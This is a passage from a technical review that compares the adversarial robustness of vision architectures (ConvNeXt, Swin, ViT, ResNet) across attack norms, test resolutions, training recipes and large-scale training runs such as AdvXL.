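Even the better comparisons pair models that differ in size or computation. With convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-T has a quarter more parameters than ViT-S but uses 8% less computation. ConvNeXt-S also has about a quarter more parameters than ViT-M, so their 3.6-point gap is weak evidence about design. The base models match best, with 88.8 million parameters for ConvNeXt and 87.1 million for the ViT, but the ViT uses 12% more computation.

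The starting networks also differed in clean accuracy. ConvNeXt-T had reached 82.1% in standard training, compared with 79.8% for DeiT-S, whose weights Singh and colleagues used to initialize ViT-S. This difference may explain some of ConvNeXt's lead.

### Swin and ConvNeXt under one recipe

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested 55 ImageNet models under many attacks and natural image shifts. They adversarially trained ResNets, ConvNeXts, ViTs and Swins themselves, using three-step PGD at 4/255. On 1,000 images, their own AutoAttack scores were as follows:

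| Size | ConvNeXt | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 54.3% | 55.6% | 43.7% |
| B | 56.8% | 57.3% | 49.7% |

ViT-S has less than half the parameters of the other two small models. These scores are about a point higher than those on the 5,000 images for the base ConvNeXt and Swin, but the order is the same.

Liu, Dong and colleagues summarize their findings by saying that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on CNNs. Their scores do not support this if ConvNeXt is counted as a CNN. Swin-B leads ConvNeXt-B by half a point, while the two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B, are 7.6 points apart. Elsewhere in the paper, they conclude that patch inputs, larger kernels and fewer activation and normalization layers matter more than self-attention. However, they did not vary these features one at a time, and removing such layers did not help in Croce and Hein's ablation.

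Another possible explanation is that Swin and ConvNeXt both reduce the grid in stages, while a ViT does not. When both models had convolutional stems, Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T scored 3.6 points higher than Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which keeps one grid size throughout, like a ViT. ConvNeXt-T has a quarter more parameters, so the grid may not account for the whole gap.

The training recipe also explains part of the ViT's deficit. Liu, Dong and colleagues based their transformer settings on Swin's, and their ViT-B scored 5 points below Singh and colleagues' ViT-B, which had a convolutional stem. Swin is just as sensitive to the recipe. An earlier Swin-B listed by Singh and colleagues, trained for 90 epochs with three-step attacks, scored 48.10%, 8 points below the Swin-B that matches ConvNeXt-B.

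Liu, Dong and colleagues measured how parts of the training recipe affected Swin-S. Without extra augmentation or regularization, it scored 48.7%. RandAugment raised this to 49.7%, MixUp to 54.9%, label smoothing to 55.4%, and averaging the parameters during training to 55.6%. This complicates the advice to use light augmentation when training from random weights, since Swin-S was trained that way and gained 6 points from RandAugment and MixUp. The longer schedule, 300 epochs compared with Debenedetti and colleagues' 110, may explain this, or Swin may tolerate augmentation better than XCiT.

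### Whether one or two points exceed the noise

The choice of test images is one source of error. Let $b$ be the share of images that only the first network classifies correctly under attack, and $c$ the share that only the second does. The gap between their scores is $b-c$, and its standard error on $n$ images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If two networks disagreed on 20% of 5,000 images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be about 0.6 points. The gap of 0.34 points between Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, or 17 images, could then easily be due to chance. The gaps of 1.4 and 1.5 points between ConvNeXts and ViTs with convolutional stems are a little more than twice the standard error.

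Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 with GELU and DeiT-S illustrate this error. The two networks tied on all 50,000 validation images, but DeiT-S led by 1.0 point (36.56% against 35.54%) on the 5,000 images that Singh and colleagues used, and the ResNet-50 led by 1.1 points (36.7% against 35.6%) on Croce and Hein's 1,000 images. A one-point lead on either sample is therefore weak evidence that one network is more robust.

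Training also adds error, but the scores appear to come from single runs, so the spread between repeated runs is unknown. Small changes in the training method give some idea of how easily a score moves. When Singh and colleagues replaced APGD with ordinary PGD as the training attack, ConvNeXt-T dropped from 46.5% to 45.4%. Adding a third attack step raised their best ConvNeXt-T from 49.5% to 50.2%.

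ConvNeXt's lead over plain ViTs is more credible than any single gap suggests, because it appears at all three model sizes when both networks are trained with heavy augmentation. The base ConvNeXt also led the base ViT after both 50 epochs (54.4% against 52.6%) and 250. But these comparisons are not independent, since they share test images and a training recipe, and better tuning of the ViT could remove a lead of 1.5 points. ConvNeXt and Swin show no measurable difference.

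### Test resolution

A classifier trained on images 224 pixels wide can also take larger ones. Singh and colleagues found that higher resolution raised robust accuracy up to a point, even though it should help the attacker. An image 256 pixels wide has 31% more values, and an l-infinity attacker may change every one of them by the full radius. The table shows results for ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, trained at 224 pixels and a radius of 4/255.

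| Test radius | 192 pixels | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

The network recognizes larger images better, which helps at every radius, but they also give the attacker more pixels to change, which hurts more as the radius grows. At a radius of 8/255, increasing the resolution to 288 pixels already lowers robust accuracy.

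Transformers also benefit from higher resolution once their position embeddings are stretched over the larger grid. At each model's best resolution, ViT-B with a convolutional stem rose from 54.7% to 55.8%, ViT-S with the same type of stem from 48.1% to 49.3%, and ConvNeXt-T from 49.5% to 50.8%. The gaps between the families stayed at about 1.5 points. ViT-S with a patch stem gained only 0.2 points. Changing the resolution can therefore move a score by about as much as the difference between the families. Using 256 pixels also raises the computation per image by about a third. The 57.3% for ConvNeXt-B at 256 pixels is not comparable with the 56.16% for Swin-B at 224.

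### A radius of 8/255

Doubling the perturbation radius sharply lowers every score but hardly changes the gap between ConvNeXt and ViT. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their 4/255 networks at 8/255, ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem scored 29.6%, again 1.4 points more than ViT-S. ConvNeXt-B scored 33.2%, but the comparison includes no ViT-B. XCiT-S and a ResNet-50 (19.7%) were both trained at 8/255 from the start, so their lower scores reflect the training recipe as well as the architecture.

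The extra training lowers clean accuracy. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B classified 71.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.9% for the version trained only at 4/255, which still had 30.4% robust accuracy at 8/255. Liu, Dong and colleagues found a similar trade-off between radii. A ResNet-152 with added denoising layers, trained at 16/255, scored 41.0% at 4/255, while an ordinary ResNet-152 trained at 4/255 scored 46.7%. At 8/255, the network with denoising layers scored higher. The ranking of networks trained at different radii can therefore change with the test radius, whatever their design.

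ConvNeXt's advantage over XCiT at 8/255 also depends on the dataset. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their ConvNeXt-T on smaller datasets at this radius and compared it with Debenedetti and colleagues' XCiT-S. On Flowers-102, whose images are as large as ImageNet's, ConvNeXt-T had higher robust accuracy (50.9% against 47.9%). On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels, both models had about 56% robust accuracy, although ConvNeXt-T had higher clean accuracy (92.7% against 90.1%).

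## Attacks of a kind not used in training

Adversarial training usually prepares a network for attacks in one norm, but an attacker can use another. Among networks trained only against l-infinity attacks, transformers keep much more accuracy than ResNets under l2 and l1 attacks. ConvNeXts come closer to the transformers and have the best average scores when researchers fine-tune pre-trained networks on small datasets.

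### The shapes of the three limits

If an image had only two pixel values, the changes allowed by an l-infinity limit would form a square, those allowed by an l2 limit a disc, and those allowed by an l1 limit a diamond with its corners on the axes. At a corner of the square, both values change by the full radius, while at a corner of the diamond only one does.

At the usual ImageNet radii, each set of allowed perturbations contains some that are far outside the others. An l2 attacker who spreads a budget of 2 evenly over $k$ values changes each by $2/\sqrt{k}$. This exceeds the l∞ limit of 4/255 when $k$ is below about 16,000, or 11% of the image's 150,528 values. An l1 attacker with a budget of 75 exceeds the same limit by spreading it evenly over fewer than about 4,800 values, or 3%. Training at 4/255 never includes such large changes to single values.

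A linear approximation shows how much this can matter. For a small change $\delta$, a score changes by about $w^{\top}\delta$, where $w$ is the score's gradient. The largest change an attacker can cause is

$$\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1,\qquad \epsilon_2\|w\|_2\qquad\text{or}\qquad \epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty$$

under an l-infinity, l2 or l1 limit respectively. Suppose the score depends equally on $k$ pixel values, each with weight $1/k$, and ignores the rest.

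| Values the score depends on | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, radius 2 | l1, radius 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.0075 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.075 |

All three scores are equally robust to l-infinity attacks, so l-infinity training does not favour any of them. But the score that depends on 1,000 values is 12 times as sensitive to l2 attacks as the one that uses the whole image, and 150 times as sensitive to l1 attacks. Two networks can therefore be equally robust to the attack used in training but differ widely in their robustness to other attacks.

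### ResNets compared with transformers

Singh and colleagues, for example, used AutoAttack in all three norms to test the two networks that Bai and colleagues had matched at 4/255. The networks were only a point apart under l-infinity attacks. Under l2 attacks, however, the ResNet-50 scored 18.16% and the DeiT-S 41.40%, and under l1 attacks they scored 3.90% and 21.82%.

Croce and Hein compared more networks on 1,000 images and added two attacks that can change pixels by any amount. One changes any 100 pixels, and the other changes a frame two pixels wide around the image. All the networks had trained only against l-infinity attacks at 4/255.

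| Network | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | 100 pixels | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU (Bai and colleagues) | 36.7% | 15.6% | 3.1% | 5.7% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU, retrained | 36.7% | 19.2% | 3.9% | 6.6% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU, patch stem and depthwise convolution | 44.0% | 34.3% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 20.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.2% | 30.6% | 9.2% | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| DeiT-S (Bai and colleagues) | 35.6% | 40.1% | 21.7% | 24.5% | 25.8% |
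| XCiT-S (Debenedetti and colleagues) | 41.7% | 45.3% | 22.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

DeiT-S and XCiT-S did best under l2, l1 and 100-pixel attacks. Transformers and convolutional networks differed little under the frame attack, where the retrained ResNet-50 came within 1.5 points of DeiT-S.

Heavy augmentation is unlikely to explain the transformers' lead, because XCiT-S was trained with light augmentation. The ResNet-50's weakness also persisted when Croce and Hein retrained it with a different recipe. Changing its architecture helped much more. With a patch stem and depthwise convolution but no attention, it gained 15 points over the retrained version against l2 attacks and 7 against l1 attacks.

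Other parts of ConvNeXt reduce l2 robustness. In Croce and Hein's step-by-step conversion of a ResNet into a ConvNeXt, the inverted bottleneck lowered l2 accuracy from 39.3% to 28.9%, though later steps recovered the loss. Layer Scale improved l-infinity accuracy but lowered l2 accuracy by 7.2 points, so a designer who looks only at l-infinity results would keep it without noticing the drop.

### Twenty designs on small datasets

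Liu and colleagues also tested their 20 adversarially trained designs in the l2 and l1 norms, and repeated the experiment on Imagenette. They conclude that transformers generalize better across attacks and that CNNs tend to overfit the l-infinity attack used in training. They attacked each network with PGD in all three norms and with AutoAttack in l-infinity. For worst-case accuracy, they counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all four attacks. The l2 and l1 radii were 1.5 and 40 on CIFAR-10, and 8 and 1,600 on Imagenette. The supplement to their study, *Appendix*, gives the Imagenette results in the last column.

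| Network | AutoAttack, l-infinity | PGD, l2 | PGD, l1 | Worst case, CIFAR-10 | Worst case, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 (transformer) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% | 52.7% |
| CoAtNet (hybrid) | 39.9% | 33.8% | 42.3% | 32.2% | 43.9% |
| ViT | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% | 31.8% |
| MLP-Mixer | 31.8% | 29.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% | 38.9% |
| VGG (CNN) | 41.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 25.3% | 44.7% |
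| WideResNet (CNN) | 44.1% | 22.6% | 23.7% | 20.9% | 42.5% |
| ResNet (CNN) | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 14.3% | 0.2% |
| CvT (transformer with convolutions) | 33.7% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 48.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet was 7 points ahead of PVTv2 under l-infinity attacks and 30 points behind it under l1 attacks. This is good evidence that the ranking under the training attack does not hold under other norms. The conclusion about the two families is less certain. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, beat every CNN in the worst case on CIFAR-10. CvT came last on CIFAR-10 but third on Imagenette, where VGG came fourth, well ahead of the plain ViT. Some of these reversals may come from the code, since Liu and colleagues used unofficial versions of the many designs that had no official CIFAR-10 version.

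The training recipe can matter more than the architecture. Liu and colleagues retrained four networks on Imagenette with stronger augmentation and a gradual increase in the radius and the number of attack steps. WideResNet's l-infinity accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.7% to 59.6%, but its l1 accuracy fell from 46.9% to 5.7%. PVTv2 improved in all three norms. They read this as confirming their conclusion, and it does fit the idea that CNNs overfit to the attack used in training. But the first recipe had produced a WideResNet with good robustness in every norm.

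The loss function also affects worst-case accuracy. On CIFAR-10, training with TRADES instead of ordinary adversarial training raised the ResNet's worst-case accuracy from 14.3% to 21.6%, but PVTv2's only from 33.5% to 35.6%.

Smaller patches made the transformers less robust to l1 attacks. Reducing PVTv2's patches from 4 pixels to 1 had helped against l-infinity attacks, but it lowered l1 accuracy from 46.1% to 24.8%. Reducing the ViT's patches from 8 pixels to 2 lowered l1 accuracy from 42.6% to 30.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that small patches make a transformer rely on local patterns, as a CNN does. In the linear example, relying on fewer pixels also increases l-infinity robustness and reduces l1 robustness, although a real network's gradient is less simple.

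### Does weight sparsity explain the difference?

Liu and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to sparse weights, meaning that most weights are close to zero. Their argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. A lower value guarantees a smaller gap between training and test performance. For linear classifiers under attack, they cite the bound

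$$R(\hat{\mathcal F})\le R(\mathcal F)+\epsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\hat{\mathcal F}$ and $\mathcal F$ are the classifiers with and without an attack of radius $\epsilon$, $d$ is the number of input values, $n$ the number of training images, and $\Theta$ a limit on the p-norm of the weights. With $p=1$, the factor $d^{1-1/p}$ equals 1 and the dimension drops out. Limiting the l1 norm tends to make weights sparse, so Liu and colleagues infer that sparsity helps. They extend the bound to a simplified transformer and report that the attention weights are the sparsest part of CoAtNet.

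The theory compares training images with new images under the same kind of attack, so it does not cover how robustness to one kind of attack relates to robustness to another. In the linear example above, concentrating the weights on fewer pixels makes l2 and l1 attacks more effective at equal l-infinity robustness, whereas the explanation would hold only if it made them less effective.

The measurements are also mixed. Liu and colleagues define the sparsity ratio as the share of weights smaller than 1% of the largest weight, so a single large weight can raise it. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.65 for the ViT and 0.15 for the ResNet, as the explanation predicts. But BoTNet, a ResNet with some attention layers, had a higher ratio than MLP-Mixer (0.77 versus 0.22) and a lower worst-case accuracy (23.2% versus 27.4%). Making a ResNet's weights sparser improved its worst-case accuracy by only about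 2 points.

Adding attention itself improved robustness only slightly further. CoAtNet with convolution in all four stages reached 27.6% in the worst case, almost twice the ResNet's score, and using attention in three stages raised this to 30.3%. Attention added 2.9 points in l2, 1.5 in l1 and 1.7 under AutoAttack in l-infinity, so it did not clearly help more against unseen attacks than against the training attack.

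Liu and colleagues also trained a ViT and a ResNet-101 on the full ImageNet. The ViT's lead in worst-case accuracy shrank to 4.7 points (24.8% against 20.1%), and its lead was no larger under l2 or l1 attacks than under l-infinity attacks. Both networks scored higher under l2 and l1 attacks than under l-infinity attacks, so the unseen attacks may have been too weak to separate the two networks.

### ViT and ConvNeXt on ImageNet

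Singh and colleagues' networks allow a stronger test, which uses modern CNNs, the full ImageNet and AutoAttack in every norm. The table shows the ViT's lead, in percentage points, over the ConvNeXt of similar size. Negative numbers mean the ConvNeXt is ahead.

| Pair | Stem | Epochs | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, ConvNeXt-T | patch | 300 | −4.6 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| ViT-S, ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 300 | −1.4 | +2.0 | +2.2 |
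| ViT-M, ConvNeXt-S | patch | 50 | −5.1 | +5.2 | +9.7 |
| ViT-M, ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 50 | −3.6 | −0.3 | +2.5 |
| ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B | patch | 50 | −4.3 | +3.6 | +9.4 |
| ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 50 | −1.8 | +4.3 | +6.4 |
| ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 250 | −1.5 | +7.2 | +8.7 |

The small networks score nearly the same, unlike DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which are far apart. The ViT does better among the base networks: after 250 epochs, ViT-B with a convolutional stem scored 56.3% in l2 and 32.1% in l1, while ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem scored 49.1% and 23.3%. Training for 250 epochs instead of 50 raised the ViT's scores in both unseen norms and slightly lowered the ConvNeXt's, which again fits the idea that CNNs overfit the training attack.

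Attention does not seem to be the cause. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has a ViT's layout but mixes tokens by convolution, ended within about a point of ViT-S against l2 and l1 attacks with either stem. When both started from random weights with a patch stem, ViT-S led by 14.7 points in l2 and 11.1 in l1. When both started from trained standard networks, the isotropic ConvNeXt led by about 4 points in each. Whether attention appears to help or hurt in these last two comparisons therefore depends on the starting weights.

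The layout may matter more. With convolutional stems, the isotropic ConvNeXt scored about 3 points higher than ConvNeXt-T against l1 attacks, although it scored lower against l-infinity attacks. Swin-B, which uses attention but shrinks its grid in stages, scored only 23.9% against l1 attacks, close to ConvNeXt-B and far below ViT-B. However, keeping one coarse grid is not enough, since XCiT-L12 also keeps one and scored 23.7%. These larger models were trained with different recipes, so the comparison can only suggest a cause.

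The training recipe alone can change ConvNeXt-T's robustness to unseen attacks by as much as the gap between the base networks. Debenedetti and colleagues' version, trained with a patch stem and light augmentation, scored 45.3% against l2 attacks and 21.8% against l1 attacks. Singh and colleagues' version, with the same stem, scored 4 points higher against l-infinity attacks but only 38.0% against l2 and 14.9% against l1. Debenedetti and colleagues' version was within a point of XCiT-S12 against both l2 and l1 attacks.

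### Fine-tuning on small datasets

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* instead finds that CNNs with supervised pre-training on large datasets often perform best. Its benchmark trains 1,440 models, one for each combination of 40 pre-trained networks, two losses (ordinary adversarial training and TRADES), three ways of fine-tuning and six datasets. Five tests of each model give 7,200 measurements. The datasets have between 1,020 and 6,922 training images. The training attack is ten-step APGD in l-infinity at 4/255.

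The five tests (clean images, corruptions and attacks in three norms) on six datasets produce 30 separate rankings $v$. The main score, called the Borda score, adds up how many places a configuration $i$ is from the bottom of each:

$$B(i)=\sum_{v=1}^{30}\left(m_v-\text{rank}_v(i)\right)$$

where $m_v$ is the lowest rank in ranking $v$. A second score adds the 30 accuracies, so dividing it by 30 gives an average accuracy. Only 12 of the 30 rankings concern l2 or l1 attacks.

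After full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, 14 of the 20 best configurations were CNNs, and all 14 were ConvNeXts. Of the other six, three were hybrids and three used attention throughout (Swin-B twice and EVA-02-B once). The result favours ConvNeXt rather than convolution in general, because older CNNs did poorly. ResNet-50 with standard pre-training ranked 64th and 65th of 80, and EfficientNet-B0, a small CNN, came last.

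The next table compares base-size networks with the same type of pre-training, all fine-tuned with TRADES. It shows average accuracy over the 30 tests.

| Pre-training | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 54.7% | 41.7% | – |
| ImageNet-22k | 66.0% | 30.7% | – |
| ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | 56.7% | 25.9% | 60.2% |
| images with captions (CLIP) | 64.7% | 42.8% | – |
| adversarial training on ImageNet | 55.4% | 30.9% | – |

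ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by at least 13 points in every row, so better pre-training data cannot explain its lead. In the one row that includes both Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B had a higher average but ranked slightly lower on the Borda score. The main contrast is between plain ViTs and networks that shrink their grid in stages, rather than attention and convolution.

### Reconciling the results

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of CNN. Transformers have their largest leads over ResNets, which also did badly in the fine-tuning benchmark. Liu and colleagues did not test a ConvNeXt. CoAtNet ranked near the top in both studies.

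ViT-B led ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet but trailed it after fine-tuning, and the scoring rule does not explain the reversal. Between Singh and colleagues' two best-trained base models with convolutional stems, the ViT leads by a total of 15 points over clean images and the three norms, using the benchmark's equal weights. ConvNeXt-B would need a 15-point lead on corrupted images to tie. TRADES explains only part of the reversal, since ConvNeXt-B also led by more than 10 points after ordinary adversarial fine-tuning in every row of the table above.

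Small datasets are not a sufficient explanation either, because Liu and colleagues found transformers ahead on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. However, their networks trained from random weights and for many more updates than those in the fine-tuning benchmark. The benchmark used batches of 1,042 images, which allows about 50 updates in 50 epochs on its smallest dataset and about 350 on its largest. Singh and colleagues' ViT-B trained for about 370,000 updates over 250 epochs. ViTs gained more than ConvNeXts from longer adversarial training on ImageNet, so a short schedule probably disadvantages them. Some of the benchmark's runs also seem to have failed. One ViT-S averaged 9% after fine-tuning, even though a fifth of its tests used clean images.

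Results with frozen features support this explanation. When the benchmark trained only the last layer, an adversarially pre-trained DeiT-S took the top two places, ahead of an adversarially pre-trained ConvNeXt-T. The DeiT-S averaged 30% with ordinary adversarial training, and the ConvNeXt-T averaged 25% with TRADES. With full fine-tuning and TRADES, the same pre-trained ConvNeXt-T reached 49% and the DeiT-S 44%. The transformer's robust features were thus at least as useful at the start, but the ConvNeXt gained more from adapting to the new data.

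## More data, larger models and the current records

The matched comparisons of ConvNeXts and ViTs only covered models up to about 90 million parameters, and their adversarial training used only ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Larger training runs have since produced much higher scores. Transformers have the highest scores, but they also received most of the extra data and computation. In the only test where a CNN was trained on hundreds of millions of images, a ViT did better, but the training method had been tuned on ViTs.

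### Adversarial training on a billion images

Three-step adversarial training needs four passes through the network for every image, so training on web-scale datasets takes too much compute. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, which splits training into a long stage that uses little compute per image and a short stage that uses more.

In the first stage, AdvXL shrinks images from 224 to 112 pixels on a side and attacks them with a single step. The second stage uses full-size images and three attack steps. A ViT with 16-pixel patches processes 49 image tokens in the first stage instead of 196, in two passes instead of four, so each image needs about one-eighth as much compute.

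Wang and colleagues tested ways to shorten the input to a ViT-B/16. They trained the model on ImageNet for 200 epochs in the first stage and 20 in the second, and attacked it using PGD-20 with the usual radius of 4/255.

| Input in the first stage | Relative cost | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| full size, 224 pixels | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| shrunk to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
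| shrunk to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| shrunk to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| one block with a quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| a random quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the images works better than dropping patches, presumably because a small image still shows the whole object. Using one, two or three attack steps in the first stage made almost no difference (52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%). Without the second stage, however, the network trained on 112-pixel images scored only 39.3%.

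Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL borrows the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The text encoder turns each caption into a vector $t_i$ and stays fixed, while the network in training turns each image into a vector $v_i$. For a batch of $n$ pairs, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i}\left(\log\frac{e^{t_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{t_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}\right)$$

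where $\tau$ is a learned temperature. The first term is small when each caption matches its own image better than the other images in the batch, and the second when each image matches its own caption best. The attack changes the pixels to raise this loss, and training adjusts the image network to lower it.

### Gains from size, data and longer training

Wang and colleagues then used larger models, a larger dataset and longer training. The fourth column gives the number of images processed in the first stage, including repeats. Computation is in units of 10¹⁹ operations. Every model was also trained on ImageNet.

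| Network | Added data | Dataset size | Images processed | Computation | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 1.28M | 256M | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 1.28M | 256M | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 1.28M | 256M | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 13M | 256M | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 13M | 789M | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
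| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21k | 13M | 789M | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 400M | 2.56B | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 1.3B | 5.12B | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

More varied data raised ViT-L/16 from 54.7% to 56.1%, even with the same number of processed images. Training three times as long on the larger dataset added another 2.2 points. The larger ViT-H/14 was barely better than ViT-L/16 with ImageNet alone but 2.2 points better with ImageNet-21k, so a larger model seems to need more data to benefit from its size. The last step in the table changes the model, the dataset and the length of training together, so their separate contributions to the 6-point gain are unknown.

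This differs from the earlier finding that pre-training on a larger set of clean images brought little or no benefit. In that work, the extra images were used only for pre-training, and adversarial training used the small dataset. AdvXL includes the extra images in adversarial training.

The largest model, ViT-g/14, has about a billion parameters. It was trained on DataComp-1B, first with 84-pixel images, then at 224 pixels and briefly at 336. The table compares its AutoAttack scores with those of the best earlier networks, which were also trained only against l-infinity attacks.

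| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-g/14, AdvXL | 1,013M | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |
| Swin-L | 197M | 78.9% | 59.6% | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem, tested at 320 pixels | 198M | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| the same ConvNeXt-L, tested at 224 pixels | 198M | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |

ViT-g beat the previous best model in l-infinity, Swin-L, by 11.4 points, and the previous best in l2 and l1, ConvNeXt-L, by 14.2 and 12.9 points. ViT-g is a plain ViT, and plain ViTs had trailed in smaller runs, so scale more than made up for their deficit.

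The l2 and l1 results depend heavily on the size of the test images. Testing ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels instead of 224 raised its l2 score by 9.2 points and its l1 score by 11.6. The larger image has about twice as many values, but the attacker's l2 and l1 budgets stay at 2 and 75, so the permitted change is smaller relative to the image. The l-infinity limit applies to each value separately, so image size does not affect it in this way. ViT-g finished its training at 336 pixels, so the 320-pixel ConvNeXt-L is probably the fairer comparison.

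Training ViT-g took about 12 times as much computation as adversarially training Swin-L. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have increased ViT-g's computation by a further factor of 20. ViT-g also had five times as many parameters and trained on a thousand times as many distinct images, so its 11.4-point lead over Swin-L does not measure the effect of the architecture.

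### A CNN on 400 million images

Wang and colleagues trained no CNN on DataComp-1B. The largest dataset on which they compared CNNs with vision transformers was LAION-400M, where they trained every network with the same two-stage recipe.

| Training data | Networks | ViT: clean, PGD-20 | ConvNeXt: clean, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-B | 73.0%, 52.5% | 73.9%, 54.2% |
| ImageNet and LAION-400M | ViT-L/16, ConvNeXt-L | 80.5%, 62.2% | 77.9%, 58.5% |

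ConvNeXt led the ViT by 1.7 points on ImageNet, in line with earlier comparisons, but trailed it by 3.7 points with the larger dataset. Wang and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt's advantage shrinks with scale, and they chose ViTs for the largest runs.

The reversal does occur in these runs, but the large models are not well matched. ViT-L has about 300 million parameters and ConvNeXt-L has 198 million, and ViT-L needs nearly twice as much computation per image. Both model size and the amount of data changed between the rows, so more data alone may not have caused the reversal.

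The training recipe is a further problem. Liu, Dong and colleagues had already trained a ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet alone, using full-size images throughout, and it scored 58.5% under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-L with 400 million more images, and it also scored 58.5%, but under PGD-20, a weaker attack. Either ConvNeXt-L gains nothing from the extra images, which would be surprising, or the low-compute first stage of training works poorly for it.

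The second explanation is plausible because ConvNeXt and Swin both shrink their grid 32-fold along each side, so a 112-pixel image leaves only about 3 × 3 cells in the last stage. Wang and colleagues gave up on Swin because its 7 × 7 attention windows no longer fit. ConvNeXt's filters are also 7 × 7, so at this size most of each filter lies outside the grid. A plain ViT keeps 7 × 7 tokens in every layer. Training a ConvNeXt-L on LAION-400M with larger images would show whether the small grid is the cause, but it would take more compute.

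Training ViTs on small images takes relatively little compute, which is still a practical advantage because it made the largest runs feasible. It is not evidence that attention resists attacks better.

### Synthetic images on CIFAR-10

WideResNets long held the best robustness scores on CIFAR-10. In 2025, Wu and colleagues challenged them with two vision transformers, ViT-B/2 and the larger ViT-L/2. They trained both using the Lion optimizer and 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The perturbation radius was 8/255 in training and testing.

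| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267M | 50M | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| RaWRN-70-16, a modified WideResNet | 267M | 50M | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85M | 50M | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 50M | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85M | 50M | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 50M | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
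| WideResNet-94-16 | over 302M | 300M | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Wu and colleagues report a gain of 3.9 points, from 71.07% for RaWRN-70-16 to 74.97% for ViT-L/2, of which 2.8 points came from training ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000. At 2,000 epochs, ViT-L/2 led RaWRN-70-16 by only 1.1 points, and the smaller ViT-B/2 led the plain WideResNet-70-16 by 0.6. With 10,000 test images, each score is uncertain by about 0.4 points, so the ViT-B/2 lead could be chance.

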